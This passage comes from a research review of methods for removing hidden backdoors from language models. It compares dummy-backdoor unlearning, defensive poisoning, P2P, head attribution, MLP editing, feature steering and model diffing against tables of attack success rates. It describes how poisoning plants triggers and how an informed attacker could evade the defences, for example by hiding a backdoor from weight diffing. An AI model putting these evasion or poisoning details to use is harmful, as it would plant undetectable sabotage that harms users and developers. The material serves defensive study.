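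The two methods Easley and Farquhar compared it with mostly failed. One of these, circuit breakers, trains a model so that its internal activity on bad prompts differs from what it was before. It appeared to partly suppress the hostile reply, but when they read the outputs, some still expressed the same hostility in other words. A test for the exact phrase would have counted those as repaired. They did not compare it with BEEAR or latent adversarial training, so the objection to the norm limit is still untested.

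AdLIRA still depends on the defender guessing what the attacker wanted. It trains on harmful instructions from a practice backdoor that the defender installs, and this backdoor has to produce the same kind of behaviour as the hidden one. BEEAR has a similar limit. Its designers expect it to work less well if, for instance, the defender is guarding against harmful requests but the attacker wants the model to insert particular web addresses. Only I-BAU and the untargeted training of Casper and colleagues don't require this guess, and the untargeted method gave the less dependable results on language models.

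The defender also needs examples of good answers. For most of its tests, BEEAR used the suspect model's own untriggered replies, which helps only if the model already refuses harmful requests reliably. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how much the starting point matters even for ordinary safety retraining. After retraining, a Qwen chat model's attack success rate fell from 56% to 6%, but a Llama base model with no prior safety training went from behaving harmfully on 10% of untriggered inputs to doing so on all of them.

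A repair that passes these tests may still have only suppressed the backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues checked for suppression in a related task, unlearning dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, by retraining the repaired models on two examples for up to 20 steps. Models repaired without latent perturbations regained an average of 74.7% of what they had lost, compared with 59.9% for models repaired with them. If backdoors behave the same way, training against perturbations would slow their return but not prevent it.

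## Planting a known backdoor and unlearning it to weaken unknown ones

Defenders plant a backdoor because unlearning it may also weaken a hidden one, if the two share internal features. The planted backdoor is easy to unlearn because the defender knows its trigger and can train the model to ignore it. AdLIRA's practice backdoor has a similar purpose, but AdLIRA also trains part of the network to act as an attacker. The methods below mostly need only ordinary fine-tuning.

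### Eight backdoors, removed one at a time

The most systematic test of this side effect is in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. The researchers planted eight backdoors in the same model, then removed one at a time and measured what happened to the other seven. The backdoors belong to four classes:

- continuing the text in French or in German;
- describing a positive or a negative situation;
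- writing a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE";
- writing everything in upper case or in lower case.

Each backdoor has its own trigger of three rare words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle" for Bob. The team used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gaperon families.

To plant the backdoors, the team continued pretraining for 50 steps on educational web pages. For each backdoor, it altered 1% of the pages (roughly 500) by cutting the text after 25 to 50 words and adding the trigger, followed by the kind of continuation an attacker would want. To remove each backdoor, it then trained the model for 20 steps on different pages. About 200 of these contained the trigger, now followed by the page's original text, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. A control run used 20 steps on pages with no triggers.

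In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing either the German backdoor or the letter-case backdoors also stopped the French one. Removing the Bob backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. Most of these effects worked in both directions. All eight backdoors survived the control run, so simple forgetting cannot explain the transfer.

In every model, the backdoors that output a fixed sentence behaved differently from the others. In the same Llama model, the Bob and Alice triggers still worked nearly every time after the researchers removed any of the other six backdoors, although removing Bob or Alice weakened some of the others. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour such as changing language. If so, removing a fixed-sentence backdoor would disturb components that other backdoors use,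 but removing those others would not disturb enough of its own components to disable it.

The removals did little damage. The Llama model's MMLU score was between 62.1 and 62.7 after the eight removals, compared with 62.8 after the control run. The extra pretraining used to plant the backdoors could do more damage, and it reduced the larger Qwen model's score from 74.7 to 70.0.

Transfer was stronger when a larger share of the removal pages contained the trigger and when the learning rate was higher. A defender can adjust both but cannot measure how much transfer results.

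### Comparing what two removals change

To find out why only some removals transferred, the team compared their effects inside the network. Take a component $\ell$, such as an attention head, and let $h_0^{(\ell)}(x)$ and $h_T^{(\ell)}(x)$ be its activity at the last token of text $x$ before and after a removal. The shift in that component is

$$d^{(\ell)}(x)=1-\cos\big(h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\,h_T^{(\ell)}(x)\big).$$

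Averaging the shift over texts that end in the trigger for backdoor $b$ gives one number per component. Let $\bar d_b$ be the list of these numbers after the removal aimed at $b$ itself, and $\bar d_{b'}^{\,k}$ the list after $k$ steps of removing a different backdoor $b'$. The Cross Activation Shift Distance, or CASD, adds up the differences:

$$\mathrm{CASD}^{k}_{b',b}=\sum_{\ell}\Big|\bar d_{b'}^{\,k,(\ell)}-\bar d_b^{(\ell)}\Big| .$$

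Suppose a network has three components, and removing the French backdoor directly shifts them by 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Before removal of the German backdoor begins, it has caused no shifts, so the distance is 0.7. If removing it later shifts the components by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on texts with the French trigger, the distance falls to 0.2. Removing the German backdoor then changes the components by nearly the same amounts as removing the French one.

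Smaller distances went with lower attack success rates, with an overall Spearman correlation of roughly 0.9 in each of the four Llama and Qwen models. The relation looks more like a threshold than a straight line. For the French backdoor in the larger Llama model, the attack success rate stayed close to 100% at large distances and dropped sharply at smaller ones. The removals that stopped this backdoor all ended with a distance below about 300, but that figure doesn't generalize because the range of distances varies with the model and the backdoor. No other removal came close enough to the Bob backdoor's own removal to stop that backdoor.

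The correlation is weaker evidence about causes than its size suggests. The shifts are measured on texts that contain the trigger, so any training that stops the backdoor will probably change the model's activity on those texts much as direct removal does. Successive steps of one run are also not independent observations. The measure ignores direction, so two removals can have a distance of zero even if they turn every component in different directions. In the smaller Llama model, the correlation for the French backdoor alone was only 0.54.

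A defender cannot use CASD to decide when to stop training. Computing it for a hidden backdoor requires knowing the backdoor's trigger and having already removed it, which would make planting another backdoor unnecessary.

### Does a later backdoor affect an earlier one?

In the Llama and Qwen models, all eight backdoors were planted at the same time, which may have made them more likely to share components. A defender who receives a poisoned model has to plant a backdoor after the attacker did. Gaperon, a French-English model family, is a better test because its developers planted the French and German backdoors during the original pretraining, and the other six were added later.

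Removing either language backdoor from the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, one of six that the team had added, reduced the attack success rates of both language backdoors, which is more useful to a defender. The paper describes this effect for only one of the six, so a defender who planted a single backdoor would have needed to pick the right one. The correlation between CASD and attack success was also lower in Gaperon, at about 0.7.

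### Planting the behaviour that the attacker wants

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, plant a backdoor with the same purpose as the hidden one. Their defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger but does know what the backdoor makes the model do, which in the main tests is to comply with harmful requests. The method has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic" and have harmful answers. Include harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't become unsafe in general.
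2. Fine-tune it on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", now paired with refusals.

The defender can plant and unlearn the known backdoor in a finished model, or mix the examples that plant it into fine-tuning data that may be poisoned. For a finished model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, planting and unlearning together took less than nine minutes on one GPU.

The table gives the percentage attack success rate of the hidden trigger in finished models. Each figure comes from 99 harmful requests, so one request changes it by about one percentage point.

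| Hidden trigger | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After | Mistral 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 83.8 | 1.0 | 84.9 | 1.0 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 7.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 86.9 | 1.0 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 2.0 | 74.8 | 1.0 | 54.6 | 0.0 |

When the researchers instead fine-tuned the Llama model on refusals of requests without any trigger, the hidden backdoors still worked 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2% of the time. After BEEAR, the Shakespearean backdoor still worked 58.6% of the time. BEEAR cut the random-string backdoor's success rate to 8.1% but ruined the model's general quality. With the dummy backdoor, MT-Bench scores stayed about level for Llama and Qwen but fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10 for Mistral.

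Iwahana and colleagues did not test the second step alone, which would train the model to refuse harmful requests containing "BadMagic" without first planting a backdoor, so it is unclear how much the planting contributes. The style results may also overstate the strength of the hidden backdoor, because rewriting harmful requests in a biblical style avoided a refusal 72% to 86% of the time even in models with no style backdoor.

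### Planting an unrelated reply

If the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants, the planted behaviour has to be something arbitrary. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, plant two triggers in the received model and train both to produce the reply "What can I say". They call the method Locphylax. During planting, a second loss pulls together the internal representations of inputs with the two triggers. If $h_i$ is the model's activity at the final layer for input $i$, $I_k$ the set of inputs with trigger $k$, $\mu_k$ their average and $\mu_{k'}$ the average for the other trigger, this loss is

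$$\sum_{k}\frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i\in I_k}\Big(\lVert h_i-\mu_k\rVert^2+\lVert h_i-\mu_{k'}\rVert^2\Big).$$

The hidden trigger doesn't appear in this formula, but Lin and colleagues found that inputs containing it also moved towards the planted ones at the final layer, and often began to produce the planted reply. In one example, a poisoned model classified the sentiment of a film review and put "Aha" before its answer when the hidden trigger was present. After planting, the same input produced "What can I say?" instead. Lin and colleagues call this intermediate stage overwriting. The defender then fine-tunes the model to answer inputs with the planted triggers correctly, which also removes the hidden trigger's new reply.

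Lin and colleagues tested the "Aha" backdoor with a single word, a short phrase and a long passage as hidden triggers. Their method cut the average attack success rate from 95.6% to 5.9% in Mistral, from 95.0% to 2.9% in Llama 3 and from 99.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples left average rates of 41% to 90%. The method's headline average of 4.41% comes from this one film-review task, although the paper describes it as covering several benchmarks.

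Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, plant their backdoors earlier, while a developer is training a model to follow instructions on data that an attacker may have poisoned. They call this defensive poisoning. The developer adds four short nonsense triggers, each to 1% of the data, and pairs each one with its own string of random words. In the finished model, the attacker's trigger sometimes produces the random words, and the planted triggers sometimes produce the attacker's behaviour.

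The developer then takes 128 clean examples and trains the model to prefer the normal answer to the random words. If $x$ is an instruction, $y$ its normal answer, $x_d$ the instruction with a planted trigger and $y_d$ the random words, the loss is

$$\ell(y\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x_d)}{p_\theta(y_d\mid x_d)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\lambda=0.1$. The first term preserves ordinary behaviour, and the second rewards the model for making the normal answer more likely than the planted one.

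In the tests, the attacker wanted rude replies or needless refusals and had poisoned 20% of the data, far more than most real attackers could. For models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the attack success rate fell from 36–96% to less than 4% in all 16 cases. The effect on ordinary instructions depended on the hidden backdoor. In Qwen3, accuracy fell from 78–85% to 77–81% when the backdoor produced rude replies, but stayed the same or rose when it produced refusals. A model trained on clean data scored 90%.

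The number of planted triggers makes a large difference. The next table gives the percentage attack success rate for rude replies in a smaller Qwen3 model.

| Planted triggers | Hidden rare token | Hidden sentence structure | Hidden fixed sentence | Hidden rewriting style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.3 | 43.6 | 95.9 | 94.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
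| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 78.9 | 81.7 | 97.2 | 38.5 |

With six planted triggers, three of the four hidden backdoors worked better than they had with no defence. Kim and Lee suggest that planting too many different backdoors teaches the model to respond specially to anything unusual in the input. They chose four triggers partly using attack success rates that a real developer could not measure. A developer who planted six, expecting more protection, could unknowingly make the hidden backdoor much more dangerous.

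### Leaving the planted backdoor in place

*P2P* (Poison-to-Poison; Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a planted backdoor without unlearning it. The method adds a harmless trigger to 20–30% of the fine-tuning data and gives those examples new labels. In a task with the labels 0 and 1, for instance, 0 becomes 2 and 1 becomes 3. When the model is in use, the operator adds the harmless trigger to every input and translates the new labels back to the original ones. For tasks with free-form answers, the planted behaviour is a prefix before the correct answer.

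The attacker's trigger pushes the model towards an old label, while the operator's trigger makes it choose among the new ones. On film reviews, this method reduced the success rates of six attacks on Llama 3.1 from almost 100% to between 4% and 11%. On news topics, the rates for Llama and Qwen3 fell from 92–99% to at most 2%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed.

P2P overrides the hidden backdoor instead of removing it. Nothing in the training breaks the link between the attacker's trigger and the behaviour, so someone who ran the model without the harmless trigger could presumably still set off the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that having to add the harmless trigger to every input limits where the method can work. P2P is better suited to a company that controls its own service than to one that releases its model's weights.

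| Method | What the defender plants | When | What the defender must know about the attack | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | the attacker's behaviour | in the finished model, or during fine-tuning | the behaviour | 55–93% | 0–7% |
| Locphylax (Lin and colleagues) | one fixed reply with two triggers | in the finished model | nothing, but needs clean examples of the task | 88–100% | 0–9% |
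| Defensive poisoning (Kim and Lee) | four strings of random words | during instruction training | nothing | 36–96% | 0–4% |
| P2P (Zhao and colleagues) | new labels or a prefix | during fine-tuning, then kept in use | nothing | almost 100% | 4–11% |

The rows cannot be ranked because the attacks differ and the figures cover only each paper's main tests (for P2P, film reviews on Llama). The first three methods aim for a lasting repair, but their figures come from tests run immediately after the repair. None of those teams retrained a repaired model to see whether the hidden backdoor would return.

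### Has the model only learned to ignore odd words?

Every trigger designed for the main experiments in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* consists of three rare words in the middle of ordinary English. Training on 200 pages where such words make no difference may simply teach a model to ignore rare words. The paper acknowledges this possibility, but its control run cannot rule it out because the control pages contained no inserted words. A better control would have used pages with three inserted rare words that had never been a trigger.

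The team's results show that learning to ignore all rare words cannot be the whole explanation. The Bob and Alice triggers have exactly the same form as the others, yet they kept working when other backdoors stopped. Unequal transfer among the other classes also suggests that the behaviour matters as well as the form of the trigger.

In a small extra test, the team replaced the trigger for positive descriptions with ten owl emojis. Removing this backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, whose trigger was still three words. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl one. The team attributes the limited transfer to having chosen two backdoors that already did not affect each other strongly, but one pair is too little evidence to confirm or rule out that explanation.

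The other papers provide better evidence because some of their hidden triggers have no odd words to ignore. Iwahana and colleagues planted a single-word trigger and weakened backdoors triggered by Shakespearean style or by sentence structure. The method also worked when they planted a style or a sentence structure and the hidden trigger was a random string. Kim and Lee's nonsense triggers cut the attack success rate of a backdoor triggered by sentence structure in Llama 2 from 96.3% to zero, while fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples left it at 94.5%. When the hidden trigger was the natural phrase "As my personal assistant," the rate fell from 83.5% to zero for rude replies and from 89.4% to 1.4% for refusals.

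Kim and Lee's measurements of the model's internal activity are less clear. They compared how planted triggers and harmless changes to the text shifted that activity. When the hidden trigger was a rare token that produced rude replies, a meaningless token that nobody had planted shifted the activity in the hidden trigger's direction slightly more than the planted triggers did. When the hidden trigger was a rewriting of the text, the planted triggers matched its direction better than a harmless paraphrase did. Learning to ignore odd insertions may therefore explain part of the success against inserted tokens, but it poorly explains the success against rewritten text.

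Lin and colleagues did not report a similar control. A useful one would test whether their model, after they planted the backdoor, also answered "What can I say" to an odd phrase that nobody had used as a trigger.

### When the hidden behaviour is of a different kind

Differences in behaviour seem to limit transfer more than differences in trigger. Iwahana and colleagues took models with a hidden backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests, and planted a second backdoor that made them put "You are stupid" before an answer. Both triggers were inserted strings. Removing the planted backdoor reduced the hidden one's success rate only from 79.8% to 61.6% in Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% in Qwen. In Mistral, the rate rose slightly, from 82.8% to 83.8%.

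The method also worked for other tasks when the planted and hidden behaviours matched. Planting and unlearning a "You are stupid" backdoor in a finished Mistral model cut the success rate of hidden backdoors with the same reply from at least 96% to at most 3%. In another test, both the hidden and planted backdoors caused wrong answers to mathematics problems. Unlearning the planted one raised Llama's accuracy with the hidden trigger present from 2.0% to 70.5%, almost as high as without the trigger. Transfer can therefore remove fixed replies, but the successful test used exactly the same reply for both backdoors.

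Kim and Lee's random words have little in common with rude replies or refusals, but transfer still worked. It failed when they replaced the random words with four ordinary sentences, such as "The cat is chasing the mouse." The hidden sentence-structure backdoor still produced rude replies 80.3% of the time, and the model followed only 22% of ordinary instructions correctly. They argue that random words are far from any normal answer, so the model groups them more readily with other abnormal behaviour, while ordinary sentences share features with good answers, and unlearning the sentences damages those features.

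Locphylax's results are hard to reconcile with this, because "What can I say" is also an ordinary sentence. Lin and colleagues report attack success rates of at most 8.25% after repairing models whose hidden backdoors made them misclassify news or comply with harmful requests. One possible reason is that planting the known backdoor overwrote the hidden one, since the hidden trigger had already lost its original effect before the recovery stage. In Iwahana and colleagues' failed test, the hidden trigger still produced harmful answers about 80% of the time after planting. The recovery data may also have helped. For harmful requests, the correct answers are presumably refusals, which would train the model directly against the attacker's behaviour to some extent. Nobody has tested both methods on the same poisoned model.

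A defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants could plant several different behaviours and unlearn them together. Iwahana and colleagues propose this but warn that it could take a lot of resources and make the model less useful. Kim and Lee's result with six triggers is another reason for caution. None of these teams tested a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, so we don't know which planted behaviour, if any, would weaken this best-known kind of sleeper agent.

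### What an informed attacker could change

An attacker who expected this defence could choose an unusual behaviour that the defender is unlikely to plant. They could also try to make the hidden backdoor work through internal changes unlike those of common backdoors, so that unlearning a typical planted one would leave it intact. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* both mention the second possibility, but neither tests it.

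A defender working on a finished model has the advantage of choosing what to plant after the attacker has delivered the backdoor. The attacker can prepare for likely choices but cannot train against the actual one. This advantage is smaller if defenders all use the same published trigger and behaviour. Varying the planted trigger is easy, and Iwahana and colleagues found that its form made little difference. Varying the planted behaviour is riskier, because the hidden backdoor can survive if the planted behaviour is a poor match for the behaviour the attacker chose.

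## Editing the internal link between trigger and behaviour

Unlearning a planted backdoor weakens a hidden one only if the two share components. A more direct approach is to find the components that connect trigger and behaviour, then delete or change them. This should do little harm to the model's ordinary performance if the backdoor has its own components, and more if it shares them with ordinary tasks.

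### Pruning neurons that clean data leave idle

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) targets neurons in image classifiers that barely activate on clean images but become active when the trigger appears. The defender deletes the neurons least active on clean images, then fine-tunes the network on clean images to restore lost accuracy. This requires clean data but not knowledge of the trigger.

Fine-tuning alone doesn't change neurons that respond only to the trigger, because gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if at least one training input activates it. Pruning alone fails if the attacker expects it and puts the backdoor into neurons that clean images also use. Fine-tuning on clean images does change those neurons, so an attacker would find it hard to evade both steps at once.

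The argument works less well for current language models. Most use smooth activation functions, so few neurons switch off completely, and neurons are only more or less idle. Pruning may also suppress a backdoor without removing it, as it did in Min and colleagues' retraining test on image classifiers.

### Attention heads that respond to the trigger

Each layer of a language model combines attention, which several units called heads carry out, with an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, searched for the heads that carry a backdoor's signal. They needed the trigger to do so:

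1. Run the poisoned model on triggered prompts and record the average output $\bar a_h$ of each head $h$ at the last token.
2. Run it on a clean prompt $x$, replace the output of one head with $\bar a_h$, and measure how much more likely the attacker's answer $y'$ becomes:

$$P(y'\mid x,\,a_h=\bar a_h)^{1/|y'|}-P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}.$$

3. Average this effect over many prompts, rank the heads, and set the outputs of the top ones to zero on triggered prompts.

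The exponent corrects for the length of the answer. The team also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total, to get a "backdoor vector" that they could subtract from the model's activity at a single layer. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with the vector applied at whichever layer worked best.

| Model | Backdoor | Before | 32 heads set to zero | Vector subtracted |
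|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | wrong news label | 100 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | fixed refusal | 100 | 69.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | complies with harmful requests | 75.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | wrong news label | 91.9 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | fixed refusal | 100 | 90.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | complies with harmful requests | 78.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 |

The paper's headline result, that removing about 3% of the heads cuts the attack success rate by over 90%, holds for only two of the six models.

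Even these figures can overstate how well the method works. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a replication of the fixed-refusal tests, points out that the original measure counts only one exact sentence. Setting 32 heads to zero cut the Llama model's attack success rate to 65%, but about 99% of its answers were still refusals, many beginning "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". Subtracting the vector restored good answers to only 46% of their normal frequency in Llama and 28% in Qwen. The original measure also favoured the wrong layer in Llama, layer 20, when subtracting the vector at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers.

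Setting heads to zero also made the models perform worse on ordinary prompts, and they began to refuse harmless requests. This damage started no later than the improvement on triggered prompts, so no number of heads tested in the replication gave the improvement without the damage.

It is also unclear how many attention heads a backdoor depends on. Lin and colleagues, who developed Locphylax, report that disabling a single head in certain layers of Qwen2.5 7B cut the attack success rate by 38% to 60%. Yu and colleagues used the same model and nearly the same trigger phrase, but found that zeroing the top-ranked head had no effect on the fixed refusal. The teams disabled heads in different ways, which may explain part of the difference. The attacker may have some control over the number of heads involved. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), an attack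 that forces selected heads to attend to the trigger worked about equally well however many heads were selected.

### Triggers that use ordinary language heads

An attention head that carries the trigger's signal may also have other functions. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues tested this on the French and German triggers in the Gaperon models in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026). They compared the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length, so this method also requires knowing the trigger. They inserted each head's average output from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs and measured how much more likely the first French or German word became. They then repeated the test without triggers, comparing English passages with passages in the target language.

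This gave two lists of ten heads for each language, one for the trigger and one for ordinary text. If the lists share $X$ heads, their Jaccard index is

$$J=\frac{X}{20-X}.$$

The overlap index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. For random lists, the expected index is below 0.01. The French and German triggers also shared heads. That fits the finding in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that removing either backdoor removed the other. The paper studied this kind of transfer with its Cross Activation Shift Distance.

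Deleting the shared heads would be a poor way to remove the backdoor. In German, it made the right continuation harder to predict both after the trigger and after ordinary German text, so it damaged the models' language ability along with the backdoor. In French, it had no significant effect on either prediction in the two larger models, which suggests that the backdoor would have survived. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the French result to the large amount of French in the training data, which probably gave the models other ways to produce the same output.

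The trigger's signal forms much earlier, within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers in most cases. Cutting it there might leave the language heads intact, but the team did not try this. These models could already switch languages, so it is also unclear whether harmful backdoors reuse ordinary components in the same way.

### Redundant links across the MLP layers

The earlier *Analyzing and Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* located the backdoor mechanism mainly in the MLPs of the first layers, together with the initial word vectors. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, found a more spread-out mechanism in larger chat models. They took a poisoned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and undid parts of the change that poisoning had made to its weights:

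- Undoing every change to attention left the backdoor working.
- Undoing every change to the MLPs stopped it.
- Undoing the MLP changes in a run of neighbouring layers stopped it only if the run covered at least 12 of the 32 layers. If they also undid the attention changes, four to six layers were enough.
- Moving the MLP changes to different layers left the backdoor working.

Li and Kim conclude that the MLPs store the link between trigger and behaviour redundantly, while attention amplifies the trigger's signal. They also suggest that activation in any single layer can carry the backdoor. This fits poorly with their finding that undoing the changes to 12 layers stops the backdoor, even though 20 changed layers remain.

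Li and Kim removed only what poisoning had added, whereas Yu and colleagues deleted an attention head's whole output, including everything the head had learned in pretraining. This difference could reconcile their seemingly contradictory results. A head that poisoning never changed can still detect an unusual phrase and pass that information to an MLP that poisoning did change. The head can therefore be necessary for the backdoor without containing anything the attacker put there. This would also explain why deleting heads harms ordinary answers.

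The researchers needed the trigger and the original weights for these checks. Their repair method needs neither. It uses planted backdoors to locate suspicious components, instead of unlearning them as the methods in the previous section do. Starting from the suspect model $\theta_{\text{sus}}$, the defender makes six pairs of models. In pair $i$, one model learns a new backdoor mixed with clean examples, and the other learns the clean examples alone. The trigger, the behaviour and the clean data differ between pairs. The difference within each pair is

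$$\Delta_i=(\theta_i^{\text{bd}}-\theta_{\text{sus}})-(\theta_i^{\text{clean}}-\theta_{\text{sus}})=\theta_i^{\text{bd}}-\theta_i^{\text{clean}} .$$

Both models inherit any hidden backdoor, so it largely cancels. What remains shows where this model changes when it learns a backdoor. With $N$ pairs, each MLP unit $j$ gets the score

$$s_j=\frac1N\sum_i\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert_2+\lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\}.$$

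The first term is high for units that change a lot, and the second for units that change in the same direction each time. The defender resets the highest-scoring units to random values, then fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples for five passes. If the suspect weights come as a LoRA adapter, the defender sets the corresponding parts of the adapter to zero instead.

The next table gives the average attack success rate over five kinds of attack, in per cent.

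| Model and backdoor | Before | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Li and Kim, all weights | Li and Kim, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 28.2 | 29.2 | 10.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, sentiment | 52.4 | 52.2 | 17.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, refusal | 82.0 | 82.7 | 45.6 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, refusal | 87.7 | 87.8 | 61.8 | 26.5 | 12.9 |

The refusal rows are the better test because two of the five sentiment attacks worked less than 7% of the time before any repair. The method clearly beats fine-pruning on the refusal rows, though about a quarter of the attacks still work in the larger model when it edits all the weights. Li and Kim report similar results for Mistral and for Code Llama models that insert malicious code.

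The adapter results are less useful than they look because the benchmarks measure general ability rather than the skill the adapter was meant to add. A defender who trusts the underlying model could remove the backdoor by discarding the adapter, so the method is worth using only if it preserves that skill.

The repair preserved general ability fairly well. In one case, the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.5 out of 10 on MT-Bench and the repaired one scored 5.7, compared with 6.3 for a clean model. Fine-tuning without any reset raised the score to 5.8, so fine-tuning probably accounts for most of the recovery.

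There is only weak evidence that the method finds what Li and Kim call a common "signature". On one refusal backdoor, ranking units only by how much they changed reduced the attack success rate to 10.3%. Adding the test for a common direction gave 10.7% and improved general ability by about half a point. The direction test alone left the attack success rate at 77.0%. Using several pairs mattered far more than adding the direction test, since a single pair left the rate at 40.9%.

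The defender also must choose how much to reset without being able to measure the attack success rate. Li and Kim reset 3% of the MLP units in the smaller Llama model and 8% in the larger one. For Mistral, they also suppressed some attention heads.

### Features that several backdoors share

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for mechanisms shared across backdoors in the model's activity instead of its weights, using sparse autoencoders to split that activity into features. For each backdoor, they ran a clean Qwen3 model and its poisoned version on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features whose activity differed most. Finding these features therefore required both the trigger and the clean model.

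Five features appeared on at least two of the lists for three source backdoors. The team then steered the poisoned models by changing their activity $h$ along a feature's direction $d_i$:

$$h'=h+\alpha d_i .$$

Applying a negative $\alpha$ to triggered prompts tests whether the backdoor depends on the feature, and applying a positive $\alpha$ to clean prompts tests whether the feature alone can produce the behaviour. The table shows how much suppressing each of three features reduced the attack success rate, in per cent.

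| Backdoor | Used to find the features? | Feature 3459 | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | yes | 98 | 89 | 98 |
| Writes a fixed threat | yes | 100 | 97 | 8 |
| Refuses harmless requests | no | 0 | 100 | 44 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | no | 14 | 81 | 79 |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | no | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| Wrong sentiment, edited weights | no | 22 | 5 | 42 |

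The features affect backdoors that the team had not used to find them, but suppressing no single feature stops every backdoor. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could not tell which feature to suppress. Amplifying feature 3459 on clean prompts produced the wrong sentiment 89% of the time and the unsafe advice 78%, but the refusals only 1%. The third source backdoor locks the model until the user supplies a password, so its trigger restores normal behaviour. Suppressing the features had no effect on this backdoor, but amplifying them could unlock the model.

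Steering serves as a diagnostic tool in this work. The defence is Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, which suppresses the five directions while the model trains on poisoned data. The developer doesn't need to know the new trigger. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this method reduced the attack success rate from 89% to 2% for the country backdoor and from 100% to 8.6% for the sentiment backdoor. On a small Gemma model, it reduced the rate for the country backdoor only from 32.3% to 29.2%. The method works only during training, so it cannot repair a poisoned model that someone has already downloaded.

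Mahmoud and colleagues report that general ability on MMLU stayed about the same. However, the two larger Qwen models scored close to 25% with or without the defence, which is what guessing gives on a test with four options. Their scores therefore can't be used to judge whether the defence reduced their ability.

The five shared features also neither responded strongly to a backdoor of another type nor gave reliable control over it. The team trained a model on data that associated the year 2027 with Israel, and the model then favoured Israeli answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. Only two other features did both, and they were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects, so a defender looking for a feature that controls backdoors in general would have missed them.

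### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Model diffing compares a suspect model with the one it came from. That earlier model is often available when a third party has fine-tuned a public model, or when a company has kept its own earlier version. But if the backdoor came from poisoned pretraining data, there may be no earlier version, and any later checkpoint will probably have the same backdoor, so the comparison won't reveal it.

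Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several such methods on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model without giving them the trigger. Their best method subtracts the predecessor's weights from the suspect's and splits the difference into directions:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}.$$

Here $v_i$ is a pattern that the changed weights respond to, $u_i$ is what they add to the model's activity in response, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. To turn $u_i$ into a ranked list of words, the method uses an estimate of how the later layers transform it. For a backdoor that made the model talk about whales, a whale-related word ranked first. In 11 of 12 tests across five backdoors, a word describing the behaviour ranked in the top ten.

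An attacker can hide the backdoor from each method. The table gives the best rank of any whale-related word among about 72,600 words, where 1 is ideal.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Penalty on whale words in clean answers | Hidden units reordered | Only input-reading weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Internal activity | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
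| Output probabilities | 1 | over 8,500 | 1 | 1 |

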